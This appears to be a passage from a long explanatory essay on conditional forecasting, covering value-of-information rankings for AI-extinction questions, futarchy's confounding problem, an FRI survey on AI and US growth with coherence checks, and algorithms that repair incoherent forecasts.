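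Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often Metaculus's conditional and unconditional forecasts disagree. Metaculus has the data to measure this, since every conditional pair is built from a parent page and a child page. A fair count would have to compare each person's forecasts from the same day, because aggregates can break the law of total probability even when each person's forecasts are coherent.

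### Choosing a parent worth asking about

A pair is of little use if the parent's outcome would hardly change the forecast for the child. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find better parents, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a deadline, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. The events form a tree that branches on whether each one happens.

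The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team used their forecasts, along with rankings from stand-ins for the experts, to pick 13 questions for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question.

To rank the questions, the team measured how much a forecaster expects to learn from the parent's outcome. Write p for the current forecast of the child and q for the revised one. The gain from the revision is:

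D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much a person who now believes q expects to improve their logarithmic score, the log of the probability they gave to what actually happened, by switching from p to q. The value of information is the average gain over the parent's two outcomes:

VOI = P(A) × D(P(B given A), P(B)) + P(not A) × D(P(B given not A), P(B))

The study reports VOI as a percentage of its maximum, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is the value of learning the child's answer itself. The Bing pair would score about 1% if Bing had an even chance of reaching 5%.

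For comparison, the study applied the same measure to popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. These are some of the average scores:

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their assets, voting, travel or other basics | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
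| By 2070, high AI investment with poor signs for safety | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AGI that passes tests of alignment (of doing what people intend) | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Before 2040, AI matches human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms because their users pick questions that interest them, whether or not the answers would help much in forecasting extinction.

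The averages also depend heavily on individual answers. One superforecaster gave the 2030 question about people losing access to basics a 0.5% chance, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The formula scores this answer at 25% of the maximum, while the other seven people's answers averaged about 0.5%. Without this answer, the 2030 interview questions would average about 0.8%, still well above the roughly 0.1% for the popular ones.

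The experts' ratings support the method less strongly. The popular question about AI matching human intelligence ranked third of the 13 they rated, though only four to six experts answered each question. Another limitation is that the eight superforecasters had already debated AI risk at length with people more worried than they were, in the project that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes.

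Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has hosted ten of the questions since August 2024. The first real test comes in 2030, when researchers can ask the original forecasters for new probabilities of extinction and check whether those probabilities moved as the forecasters had said they would.

### Asking for numbers that can be compared

The parent should have exactly the same wording as a question that already has forecasts. Metaculus enforces this by building pairs only from existing questions, and it resolves each pair automatically when those questions resolve. The earlier comparison of the superforecasters with Metaculus lacked this safeguard, so it relied on the assumption that two definitions of AGI matched.

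The same group should answer all four parts, so that a difference between crowds can't explain a failed test. If two crowds already exist, each should answer both conditional questions, as in the growth crowd example.

People also make mistakes within a single pair, so a survey should check answers as they come in. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, an event 20%, and extinction given the event 10% has contradicted themselves, because the last two numbers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often made this mistake at first. Their survey prompted forecasters to revise contradictory answers, and the team followed up on any contradictions that remained.

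When a question has more than one parent, forecasters can give a probability for every combination of the parents' outcomes. McCaslin and colleagues did this with four parent questions, which make 16 scenarios. They required each person's scenario probabilities to add up to 100% and showed each person the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied. The group's combined answers implied 0.94%, compared with an average of 0.25% in the main survey months earlier. Two of the seven participants had raised their forecasts in between, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, which accounts for about half a percentage point of the difference. Some of the rest may come from averaging the scenario probabilities and the conditional forecasts separately before multiplying them.

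The child question needs a later deadline than the parent question. One pair that Metaculus suggested asks whether the US will go to war with China by 2035 if Chinese GDP overtakes American GDP by 2030, which leaves at least five years for the change in GDP to have an effect. Another asked whether TikTok's American business would be sold before 2024 if the US didn't ban the app before 2024. Because both questions had the same deadline, nobody could be certain that the condition held until the time for a sale had run out.

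Even when the child question has a later deadline than the parent, the two conditional forecasts can understate the parent's effect. Suppose the parent question is whether human-level AI arrives by 2040, and the child question is whether there is a year of 30% growth by 2055. The "if no" branch then includes AI that arrives in 2041 and has 14 years to speed up growth, so the two forecasts may be close together even if AI matters a great deal. Barnett's question avoids this by counting 15 years from whenever the AI arrives. But when the period starts with the parent event, there is no "if no" branch and no unconditional question that covers the same period, so the four-number test can't be applied.

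**Which number to leave out.** A survey that has room for only three questions should usually derive the child's unconditional probability. The other three can be very sensitive to small errors. Take the Bing pair with a 10% chance for the parent, and suppose the forecast for Alphabet's fall is one point too high:

| Number derived from the other three | Child forecast correct (45.2%) | Child forecast a point too high (46.2%) |
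|---|---|---|
| Fall if Bing reaches 5% | 56% | 66% |
| Fall if Bing doesn't | 44% | 45.1% |
| Bing reaches 5% | 10% | 18.3% |

Deriving the fall itself is much safer, since a one-point error in any of the other three changes it by less than a point. McCaslin and colleagues asked for the parent, the child and the child if yes, and derived the child if no, which is also reasonable when the parent is unlikely. In the earlier interviews, they had asked for the child and the child if yes but not the parent. They later regretted this, because neither the coherence check nor the value of information can be calculated without it.

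### Forecasts that rarely count

When the parent question resolves No, Metaculus annuls the "if yes" forecast, and prediction markets return the stakes. This is the only fair way to score a conditional forecast, but it gives people little reason to think about conditionals whose parent is unlikely.

Suppose a parent question has a 5% chance of resolving yes, the "if yes" forecast is 40%, and careful research would show that it should be 60%. Correcting it would improve the expected Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04, if Metaculus were certain to score it. Because the chance of scoring is only 5%, the expected improvement is 0.002. The forecaster could gain as much by correcting the "if no" forecast by 4.6 points, which probably takes less work. Asking for the probability that both events happen avoids annulment but weakens the incentive further, because the same research would move that forecast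 only from 2% to 3%, for an expected gain of 0.0001.

In a market, the stake is also tied up until the question resolves. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* considers a contract priced at 50% that a trader thinks should be at 80%, with an even chance that the trade counts. The post exaggerates a little in concluding that a savings account paying 4% is the better choice. Over five years, $50 would earn $10.83 in the account and an expected $15 in the market, though with far more risk. If the trade had only a 5% chance of counting, the expected profit would be $1.50.

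The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% threshold for each event helps with this, and so can a milder version of the parent event. The institute's researchers also paid survey participants a fixed sum, which gives everyone the same reason to answer questions about unlikely parents but no extra reason to be accurate.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast gives the chance of the child in cases where the parent happens, which can differ from the parent's effect on the child. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Google's search quality declines. If it does, Bing has an 80% chance of reaching 5% market share and Alphabet has a 60% chance of falling. If it doesn't, those chances are 20% and 40%. Suppose also that Bing's market share has no effect on Alphabet. The correct forecast for Alphabet falling is then 56% if Bing reaches 5% and 44% if it doesn't, as in the launch example.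 Yet a deal that gave Bing more users would leave Alphabet's risk at 50%.

This doesn't affect the four-number test, because the law of total probability holds whatever the reason for the link. The reason matters to people who want to use the forecasts to decide whether to bring the parent about. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed making decisions this way, using markets that estimate an outcome conditional on each possible decision. He later called government by such markets "futarchy".

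Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) illustrates the appeal of conditional questions. In July 2026, a scandal raised the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of Maine's Democratic primary from 9% to 96%, while the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. If the scandal affected the Democrats' chance only by making Platner more likely to drop out, that chance was about 63.4% without him and 53.1% with him, a difference of 10.3 points. The post argues that the party should use this information, and that markets on the two conditional questions would have supplied it before the scandal.

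In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* that conditional markets can't be used this way. Suppose firing a company's chief executive would slightly raise its share price, but traders have heard a rumour that the chair of the board may want to ruin the executive. A firing would suggest that the rumour is true and that the chair might also damage the company. The price conditional on a firing would then be lower, even though the firing itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same objection in 2015.

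Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In another of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on two coins, and the organizer flips whichever has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders should bid more for coin B if they expect others to find out which way it lands. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and they will win, and if it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back. Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market and promised to reveal which way coin B lands a day before the close. Coin B's price soon rose to 90%.

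Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can fix this if the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Traders care only about cases where their bets count. Two people who agree about those cases but disagree about the others will therefore bid the same amount, so the price can't reflect both people's beliefs.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are biased but argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. In Bailey's market, the price was right by the time it closed. But Dynomight had also described a version in which the market is equally likely on any day to close or to reveal coin B's nature. A trader who doesn't care about risk would then pay about 74 cents for coin B right up to a sudden close, when its real chance of heads is 59%. Coin A's chance is 60%, so choosing coin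 B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But by the same reasoning, a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would sell for about 62 cents, and the market would still choose it over coin A.

For this version, Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends letting people with inside knowledge of the decision trade, announcing when it will happen, and rejecting about 5% of accepted proposals at random. The random rejections should give reliable estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. Hanson wants laboratory experiments to test which safeguards work.

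## A survey that tested its own forecasters: AI scenarios and the US economy

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with the economist Ezra Karger and others between October 2025 and February 2026. Each participant gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress and forecast the US economy both overall and conditional on each scenario. Karger's team then contacted experts whose answers looked inconsistent.

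### Who answered and what they forecast

The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. After the team removed those who didn't meet its criteria, 69 economists and 52 AI experts remained. The AI experts came in about equal numbers from AI companies and think tanks. The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, superforecasters $60 an hour, and the public $30 or $40 in total. The team offered prizes for the best written explanations, but none for accuracy.

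The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not businesses have adopted it:

- **Slow.** AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
- **Moderate.** AI completes almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid.** No freelance software engineer can outperform AI, automated researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months, and robots can do the full range of factory tasks.

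Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would pick each scenario as the best match. They also saw an earlier panel's average answers, which were about 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. The probabilities below are group means and the growth forecasts are medians. Growth is the average annual rate for the US over the five years to the start of 2030 or 2050.

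| Group | Probability of slow, moderate, rapid | Growth to 2030 in each | Overall | Growth to 2050 in each | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39%, 47%, 14% | 2.0%, 2.6%, 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.0%, 2.8%, 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 38%, 46%, 16% | 2.3%, 3.0%, 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.6%, 4.0%, 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45%, 42%, 13% | 2.2%, 2.6%, 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.2%, 2.6%, 4.0% | 2.5% |
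| Public | 41%, 41%, 18% | 2.0%, 2.7%, 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.2%, 3.0%, 4.5% | 3.0% |

For the 2030 forecasts, the growth period ends at the start of 2030, but the panel judges AI at the end of that year, so AI that reaches the rapid level in mid-2030 can't have affected the growth figure. The 2050 forecasts don't have this problem.

The best defence of the superforecasters' low growth forecasts in the 2022 tournament was that the tournament's definition of AGI was too easy to meet. The rapid scenario is much harder to meet, but superforecasters still expect only 4% growth in the late 2040s if it happens. That weakens the defence, although a five-year average of US growth could miss an earlier surge or one in another country.

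### Seven flags

Karger's team checked each person's median forecasts with seven tests, which it calls flags. One compares the overall forecast q with the forecast implied by the scenarios:

q̃ = p(slow) × q(slow) + p(moderate) × q(moderate) + p(rapid) × q(rapid)

The flag goes up when |q − q̃| > 5 × |q|.

This threshold is very loose. If the overall forecast is 2.5%, the difference must exceed 12.5 points to be flagged, so the implied forecast must be above 15% or below −10%. Someone with the economists' average probabilities and typical slow and moderate forecasts would have to expect growth of about 93% a year in the rapid scenario to be flagged. The flag is useless for labour-force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who work or are looking for work), because with an overall forecast of 60%, the implied forecast would have to exceed 360%. The 5 may be a slip for 5%, which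 would allow an implied growth forecast between about 2.4% and 2.6%.

But a tolerance of 5% would be too strict, because the formula is exact for means and the survey asked for medians. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expects 30% growth in it, and otherwise expects 2.5% growth with a standard deviation of one point. The weighted average is 6.4%, but the median of their overall distribution is 2.7%. A coherent forecaster's answer can therefore be far from the forecast the formula implies.

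The range flag goes up when the overall forecast is outside the range of the three scenario forecasts:

q < min(q(slow), q(moderate), q(rapid)) or q > max(q(slow), q(moderate), q(rapid))

Unlike the implied forecast, this test is exact for medians. Let X be growth, and let m and M be the smallest and largest scenario medians. Assuming X has a single overall median:

1. In every scenario P(X ≤ M) is at least ½, so the weighted average of these probabilities is too, and the overall median is at most M.
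2. In every scenario P(X ≥ m) is at least ½, so by the same averaging the overall median is at least m.

The proof requires the scenarios to be exclusive and exhaustive, as the survey's are. It extends the rule for conditional pairs, where the overall median must lie between the two conditional medians. But the range flag doesn't use the scenario probabilities, so someone who gives the rapid scenario a 1% chance can repeat their rapid forecast as their overall forecast without being flagged.

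Coherent people can trigger the other five flags:

| Flag | What triggers it | A coherent view that would |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Forecasts don't rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid | Moderate progress raises growth, but rapid progress ends in catastrophe |
| Direction | AI's effect runs opposite to the one that more than 85% of participants expect | AI keeps older people healthy enough to work, so participation rises |
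| Timeline | AI's effect has opposite directions in 2030 and 2050 | Growth surges while firms adopt AI, then falls below its old rate |
| Size | Growth outside −2% to 30%, or participation outside 25% to 85% | Robots build more robots, and growth reaches 32% a year |
| Jobs | Unemployment and three groups of occupations add up to more than 100% of the labour force | Lopsided uncertainty, which can push the sum of one person's medians above 100% |

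The team acknowledges that many reasonable forecasts break these rules and says one aim was to catch typing errors. The direction flag is the most questionable because it measures agreement with other participants. An expert who receives a message about it may move towards the majority, making the group look more united than it is.

### Showing people their own contradictions

The team emailed the flagged economists, AI experts and superforecasters, explained the check, and showed them the answers that had failed it. Forecasters could revise those answers or keep them if they reflected their real views. This let them choose which number to correct, which a mathematical adjustment would not. Anyone who reported spending a lot of time on this could receive another $50. The team didn't contact the public, whose forecasts had several of the same problems.

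Afterwards, the team removed only forecasts that still broke the range rule. It dropped all of that person's forecasts for the outcome and year in question and kept the rest. The table gives the number of people behind the main figures, and the median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, before and after the whole process:

| Group | People, growth | People, participation | Rapid growth to 2030 | Rapid growth to 2050 |
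|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 → 64 | 69 → 60 | 3.5% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 → 47 | 52 → 47 | 4.0% → 3.7% | 5.4% → 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 → 35 | 38 → 34 | 3.9% → 3.7% | 4.5% → 4.0% |
| Public | 401 → 261 | 401 → 226 | 3.8% → 3.5% | 5.0% → 4.5% |

The range flag accounts for all of these losses, since the team used no other rule to exclude answers. The yearly counts are consistent with this, given that the main figures include only people with valid answers for both years. Three economists failed on growth for 2030 and five for 2050. Five were excluded from the figures, so the three who failed for 2030 must also have failed for 2050. Among the public, 106 failed for 2030, 115 for 2050 and 140 for at least one year, so 81 people contradicted themselves in both.

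The survey lost 35% of its public respondents on growth, compared with 7% to 10% of the experts and superforecasters, who could revise their answers. This is only weak evidence that asking people to revise works, because those groups also earned far more for their time and had more practice with such questions.

### Why the medians barely moved

No group's overall growth forecast moved by more than 0.2 points, and no participation median by more than 1.1 points. Too few economists were removed to matter much, because dropping five of 69 shifts the median by at most two or three places in the ranking. About half of the economists' rapid forecasts for 2030 lie between 2.9% and 4.5%, so a shift of that size typically changes the median by about a tenth of a point. Revised answers may account for the rest of the median's fall from 3.5% to 3.3%.

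The public gives a cleaner test of removing respondents because nobody in that group could revise their answers. Removing more than a third of them lowered the forecasts for the rapid scenario by 0.3 percentage points for 2030 and 0.5 for 2050, while the overall forecast for 2030 stayed at 2.4%. A possible explanation is that some people read the overall forecast as growth without much help from AI, and then put all three scenarios above it. Removing them would lower the scenario medians and leave the overall median about the same. Testing this guess would require the individual answers.

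Weighting the responses affected the economists' results more than the coherence checks did. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those the team had invited, so the team gave extra weight to participants from underrepresented groups. This lowered the economists' rapid forecast for 2050 from 4.0% to 3.5%, while the coherence checks left it unchanged.

### Do the scenarios add up to the overall forecast?

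Each group's implied forecast can also be calculated from its mean scenario probabilities and median growth forecasts. The economists' implied forecast for 2030 is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5%.

| Group | Implied, 2030 | Stated, 2030 | Implied, 2050 | Stated, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
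| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

Only the AI experts have a sizeable gap, of 0.7 points. Some of them may expect AI to speed up growth without fully counting this in their overall forecast. But the gap isn't evidence that any of them is incoherent, because lopsided uncertainty also pulls the median below the weighted average, and the AI experts' forecasts are the most lopsided. A quarter of them expect growth of at least 10% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

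### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025 Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger's team tested this by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution. If Y is the growth rate, R the scenario and I the forecaster, the law of total variance gives:

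V[Y] = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R])

The terms measure each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario, disagreement between forecasters within a scenario, and the difference between scenarios. The team splits the last term again, into each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the total standard deviation is 1.49 points, and the parts are:

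| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.33 points |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.60 points |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.33 points |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.08 points |

Of the 5.2% between scenarios, 4.9 points are economists' own uncertainty and 0.3 points are disagreement about AI progress, which is roughly a fiftieth of the disagreement about what AI would do to growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), however, quotes a description of the full 5.2% as "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves".

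A quarter of the economists give the rapid AI scenario a probability below 7%, and another quarter give it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect similar growth in all the scenarios. The variance figures imply that average growth in the rapid scenario is only about one percentage point higher than the average across the other two, so raising its probability from 10% to 30% would add about 0.2 points to expected growth.

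The method could have produced results that supported Cunningham. In one example from the paper, one forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, but both expect growth of at least 6% in that scenario and at most 2.4% otherwise. Disagreement about the probabilities then accounts for 11% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3%.

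The decomposition also involved a stricter coherence test than any of the seven flags. Participants gave full distributions only for the rapid scenario and overall, so the team had to derive the distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, and for some people none exists. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 5% growth in it, but 2.5% overall with a standard deviation of one point. The other scenarios must then average 0.8%, and the difference between the two cases alone produces a standard deviation of two points, more than the overall forecast allows. This person could still pass the range flag by giving 2% for slow progress. For growth to 2030, the team dropped 7% of economists, 17% of superforecasters, 22% of AI experts and 38% of the public for this reason. Some of them may have coherent beliefs that don't fit the normal curves the team used.

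These shares describe disagreement within a group. To see why the groups disagree with each other, we can swap their scenario probabilities. The implied growth forecasts for 2050 are 2.6% for economists and 3.7% for AI experts. Giving economists the AI experts' probabilities raises their forecast by only 0.02 percentage points, so almost the whole gap comes from different expectations about how each scenario would affect growth.

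A second survey gives the same impression. In February 2026 the institute put many of the same questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers monthly surveys. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in Karger's survey, but the median overall growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both.

### A participant's objection

*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), written by one of the superforecasters, disagrees sharply with the group and with how the survey divides the question. The forecaster no longer had their answers to Karger's survey, but on equivalent questions for the monthly panel they gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%, and forecast American growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Weighting the other superforecasters' 2050 growth forecasts for each scenario by these probabilities gives only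 3.3%. By the survey's method, almost all of the gap between 32% and the group's 2.5% therefore comes from disagreement about economics rather than about the pace of AI progress.

Bayesian Investor rejects that reading for the later years. The writer expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, with the timing differing by perhaps a couple of years. The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, so two people can agree that progress will be rapid until then and disagree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2040. In the decomposition, this counts as disagreement about economic effects.

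Karger's team concedes that participants may have read the scenarios differently, and that some may have imagined AI far beyond the rapid threshold. The team thinks this had little effect, because participants' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. That is a fair answer for 2030, and Bayesian Investor agrees that disagreement about that year is mostly over how quickly businesses adopt AI, but it doesn't resolve the question for 2050.

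The blogger also doubts that adoption can be separated from capability over longer periods, because slow adoption by existing companies matters less if AI can start and run new ones. A third complaint is that the AI experts may be unrepresentative. Only 30 of about 2,200 invited industry professionals completed the eight-hour survey, and those who saw the least effect from AI may have been the most willing to do so.

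Both the blogger and Karger's team suspect that participants relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey charted beside the questions. Hiding the charts from a random half of the participants would test this. Separating the two kinds of disagreement about 2050 would require scenarios that describe what AI can do in 2045 as well as in 2030.

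## Adjusting published forecasts until they agree

Karger's team could email the experts whose answers clashed and ask them to reconsider. A platform with thousands of anonymous forecasters, many of whom haven't looked at a question for months, can rarely do this. It can still compute coherent forecasts from the incoherent ones it publishes if it has a rule for how far to move each number.

### The nearest coherent numbers

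Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed the rule that most later work uses, the coherent approximation principle. It replaces the stated forecasts with the coherent forecasts closest to them. If s_1 to s_n are all the forecasts a panel has stated, the task is to find the numbers p_1 to p_n that

minimize Σ (p_i − s_i)², subject to p_1 to p_n being coherent.

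The quantity to minimize is the sum of squared changes, one of the distances from coherence described earlier. The principle uses the repaired forecasts themselves as well as the size of the repair.

Panel members don't need to answer the same questions. In an example from Predd and colleagues, three people each forecast two of three events:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
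| A | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| B | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| A and B | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

Alice, Bob and Chris are each coherent, but they didn't all answer every question, and their average for "A and B" is higher than their average for B alone. The nearest repair moves both averages to their midpoint and leaves the average for A unchanged. If everyone is coherent and answers every question, the averages need no repair.

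When several people forecast the same event, each forecast adds a term to the sum, so the principle as written weights each question by its number of forecasters. A question with 100 forecasters resists change 100 times as strongly as a question with one.

The principle also has a statistical justification. If a coherent set of true values exists, and each stated forecast equals its true value plus random error of the same typical size, then the repaired forecasts are the most likely true values. But this assumption fails when the errors come from who chose to answer. In the earlier example, only sceptics forecast human-level AI, giving it a 10% chance, and only enthusiasts forecast AI-driven growth, giving it 20%. If the two groups are the same size, the principle sets both forecasts to 15%. The whole population's averages were 35% and 10.5%, so the repair moves each forecast in the right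 direction but leaves the AI forecast 20 points too low. It also implies that the growth is certain if the AI arrives, though even the enthusiasts gave that only a 33% chance.

Philosophers have not settled how to pool the opinions of people who answered different questions. In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that four existing proposals don't work.

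### One small group at a time

Solving the problem exactly is often impractical when there are many events. Predd and colleagues found a shortcut that relies on people mostly forecasting simple events. Their algorithm sorts the forecasts into small overlapping groups, such as an event and its negation, or A, B and "A and B". It replaces the first group's forecasts with the nearest coherent ones, uses the new numbers in the next group, and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle. With these groupings, each step involves at most three events.

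Suppose a platform gives human-level AI a 45% chance by 2035 and a 40% chance by 2040, and gives "no human-level AI by 2040" a 50% chance. The first group is the two deadlines, and the second is the 2040 forecast and its negation:

| | By 2035 | By 2040 | Not by 2040 | Error if AI arrives by 2035 | Error if 2036 to 2040 | Error if later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 45% | 40% | 50% | 0.913 | 0.813 | 0.613 |
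| After the first group | 42.5% | 42.5% | 50% | 0.911 | 0.761 | 0.611 |
| After the second group | 42.5% | 46.25% | 53.75% | 0.908 | 0.758 | 0.608 |

The errors are summed Brier scores. They fall at each step whatever the outcome, and Predd and colleagues prove that a full cycle of the algorithm never raises the total.

The final row is coherent, so the algorithm stops there, but it isn't the coherent set nearest to the stated forecasts. Starting with the second group gives 45%, 45% and 55%, which is closer (the squared changes sum to 0.0050 instead of 0.0059). The order doesn't affect the final result if all the rules are equations, but it can if a rule is an inequality, such as "at least as probable". Dykstra's algorithm, a variant that undoes each group's previous correction before repairing the group again, converges to the nearest set.

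A more serious limitation is that small groups can miss a contradiction. The algorithm would not change the earlier example of three events at 50% each. Larger groups would reveal the contradiction but take longer to solve.

### A better total score, whatever happens

The errors in the table fall in every outcome because, for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove this dominance theorem for any continuous proper scoring rule, with scores added up over all the questions. They also prove that no other set scores at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome.

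For the Brier score, the proof that a better coherent set of forecasts exists is geometric. The coherent sets form a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecasts to the corner for the outcome that occurs. Let s be the stated forecasts, p the nearest point of the shape, and v any corner. Because the shape is convex, the angle at p between s and v is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from s to v is then at least the sum of the squared distances from s to p and from p to v. Moving from s to p therefore lowers the score by at least the squared distance moved, whichever outcome occurs. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues use the same argument with a different measure of distance.

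Suppose two outcomes exclude each other and cover every case, and a platform gives each of them 60%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 50% and 50%:

| | Error on the outcome that happens | Error on the other outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 60% and 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Repaired, 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The total improves by 0.02 whichever outcome happens, but the forecast for the outcome that happens gets worse by 0.09. A user who cares about only one of the two questions has no guarantee that its forecast will improve. The guaranteed gain in the total is small because it is the sum of the squared changes. Moving both forecasts by ten points improves the total by 0.02, but moving both by one point improves it by only 0.0002.

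The repair must also match the scoring rule. Suppose a page gives three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes 60%, 50% and 2%. The nearest consistent set by squared change is 55%, 45% and 0%, which improves the Brier score whichever outcome occurs. Under a logarithmic score, however, a 0% forecast for an outcome that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Hess and Levine describe the distance that corresponds to the logarithmic score. For a list of exclusive outcomes, minimizing it shifts the log-odds of every forecast by the same amount, giving about 54%, 44% and 1.6%. A platform that publishes forecasts of rare catastrophes should probably use this version even if it doesn't score them logarithmically, because it never reduces a small probability to zero.

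### Tests on people

Predd and colleagues tried their algorithm on five older sets of forecasts. Each person had given probabilities for 34 events, of which ten were simple and 24 were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table shows average Brier scores:

| Topic and forecasters | People | As stated | Each person repaired separately | Simple average of the panel | Panel pooled and repaired |
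|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, MBA students | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators, students | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| A basketball game, fans | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Another game, fans | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution, homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The theorem already guaranteed that repairing each person's forecasts would help, and that pooling and repairing would beat the simple average, so the data show only how large the gains were. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and lower is better. The MBA students and the homeowners both scored worse than 0.25, and repairing each person's forecasts separately didn't bring either group below it. Pooling and repairing brought both groups below 0.25, though the MBA students only by 0.005.

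A second measure, the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't, gives better evidence that the repair helps, because the theorem doesn't cover it. Repairing each person's forecasts separately raised this difference on all five topics, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for the MBA students. Pooling the panel's repaired forecasts then lowered it on four of the five.

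The shortcut reduced accuracy only slightly. For the MBA students, solving the full problem for each person gave an average Brier score of 0.272, compared with 0.273 using small groups. The algorithm processed their 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds, while Osherson and Vardi's original method took hours.

The largest test, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011), used nearly half a million forecasts about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, or roughly 30 each. It gave more weight to people who seemed credible, measured in one version by how coherent their own forecasts were and in the other by how close those forecasts were to the consensus. Both versions were significantly more accurate than the unweighted algorithm and took about as long to run. A companion paper on the same data,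 *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability*, found that accuracy also improved when the repair held some constraints fixed or corrected for known psychological biases.

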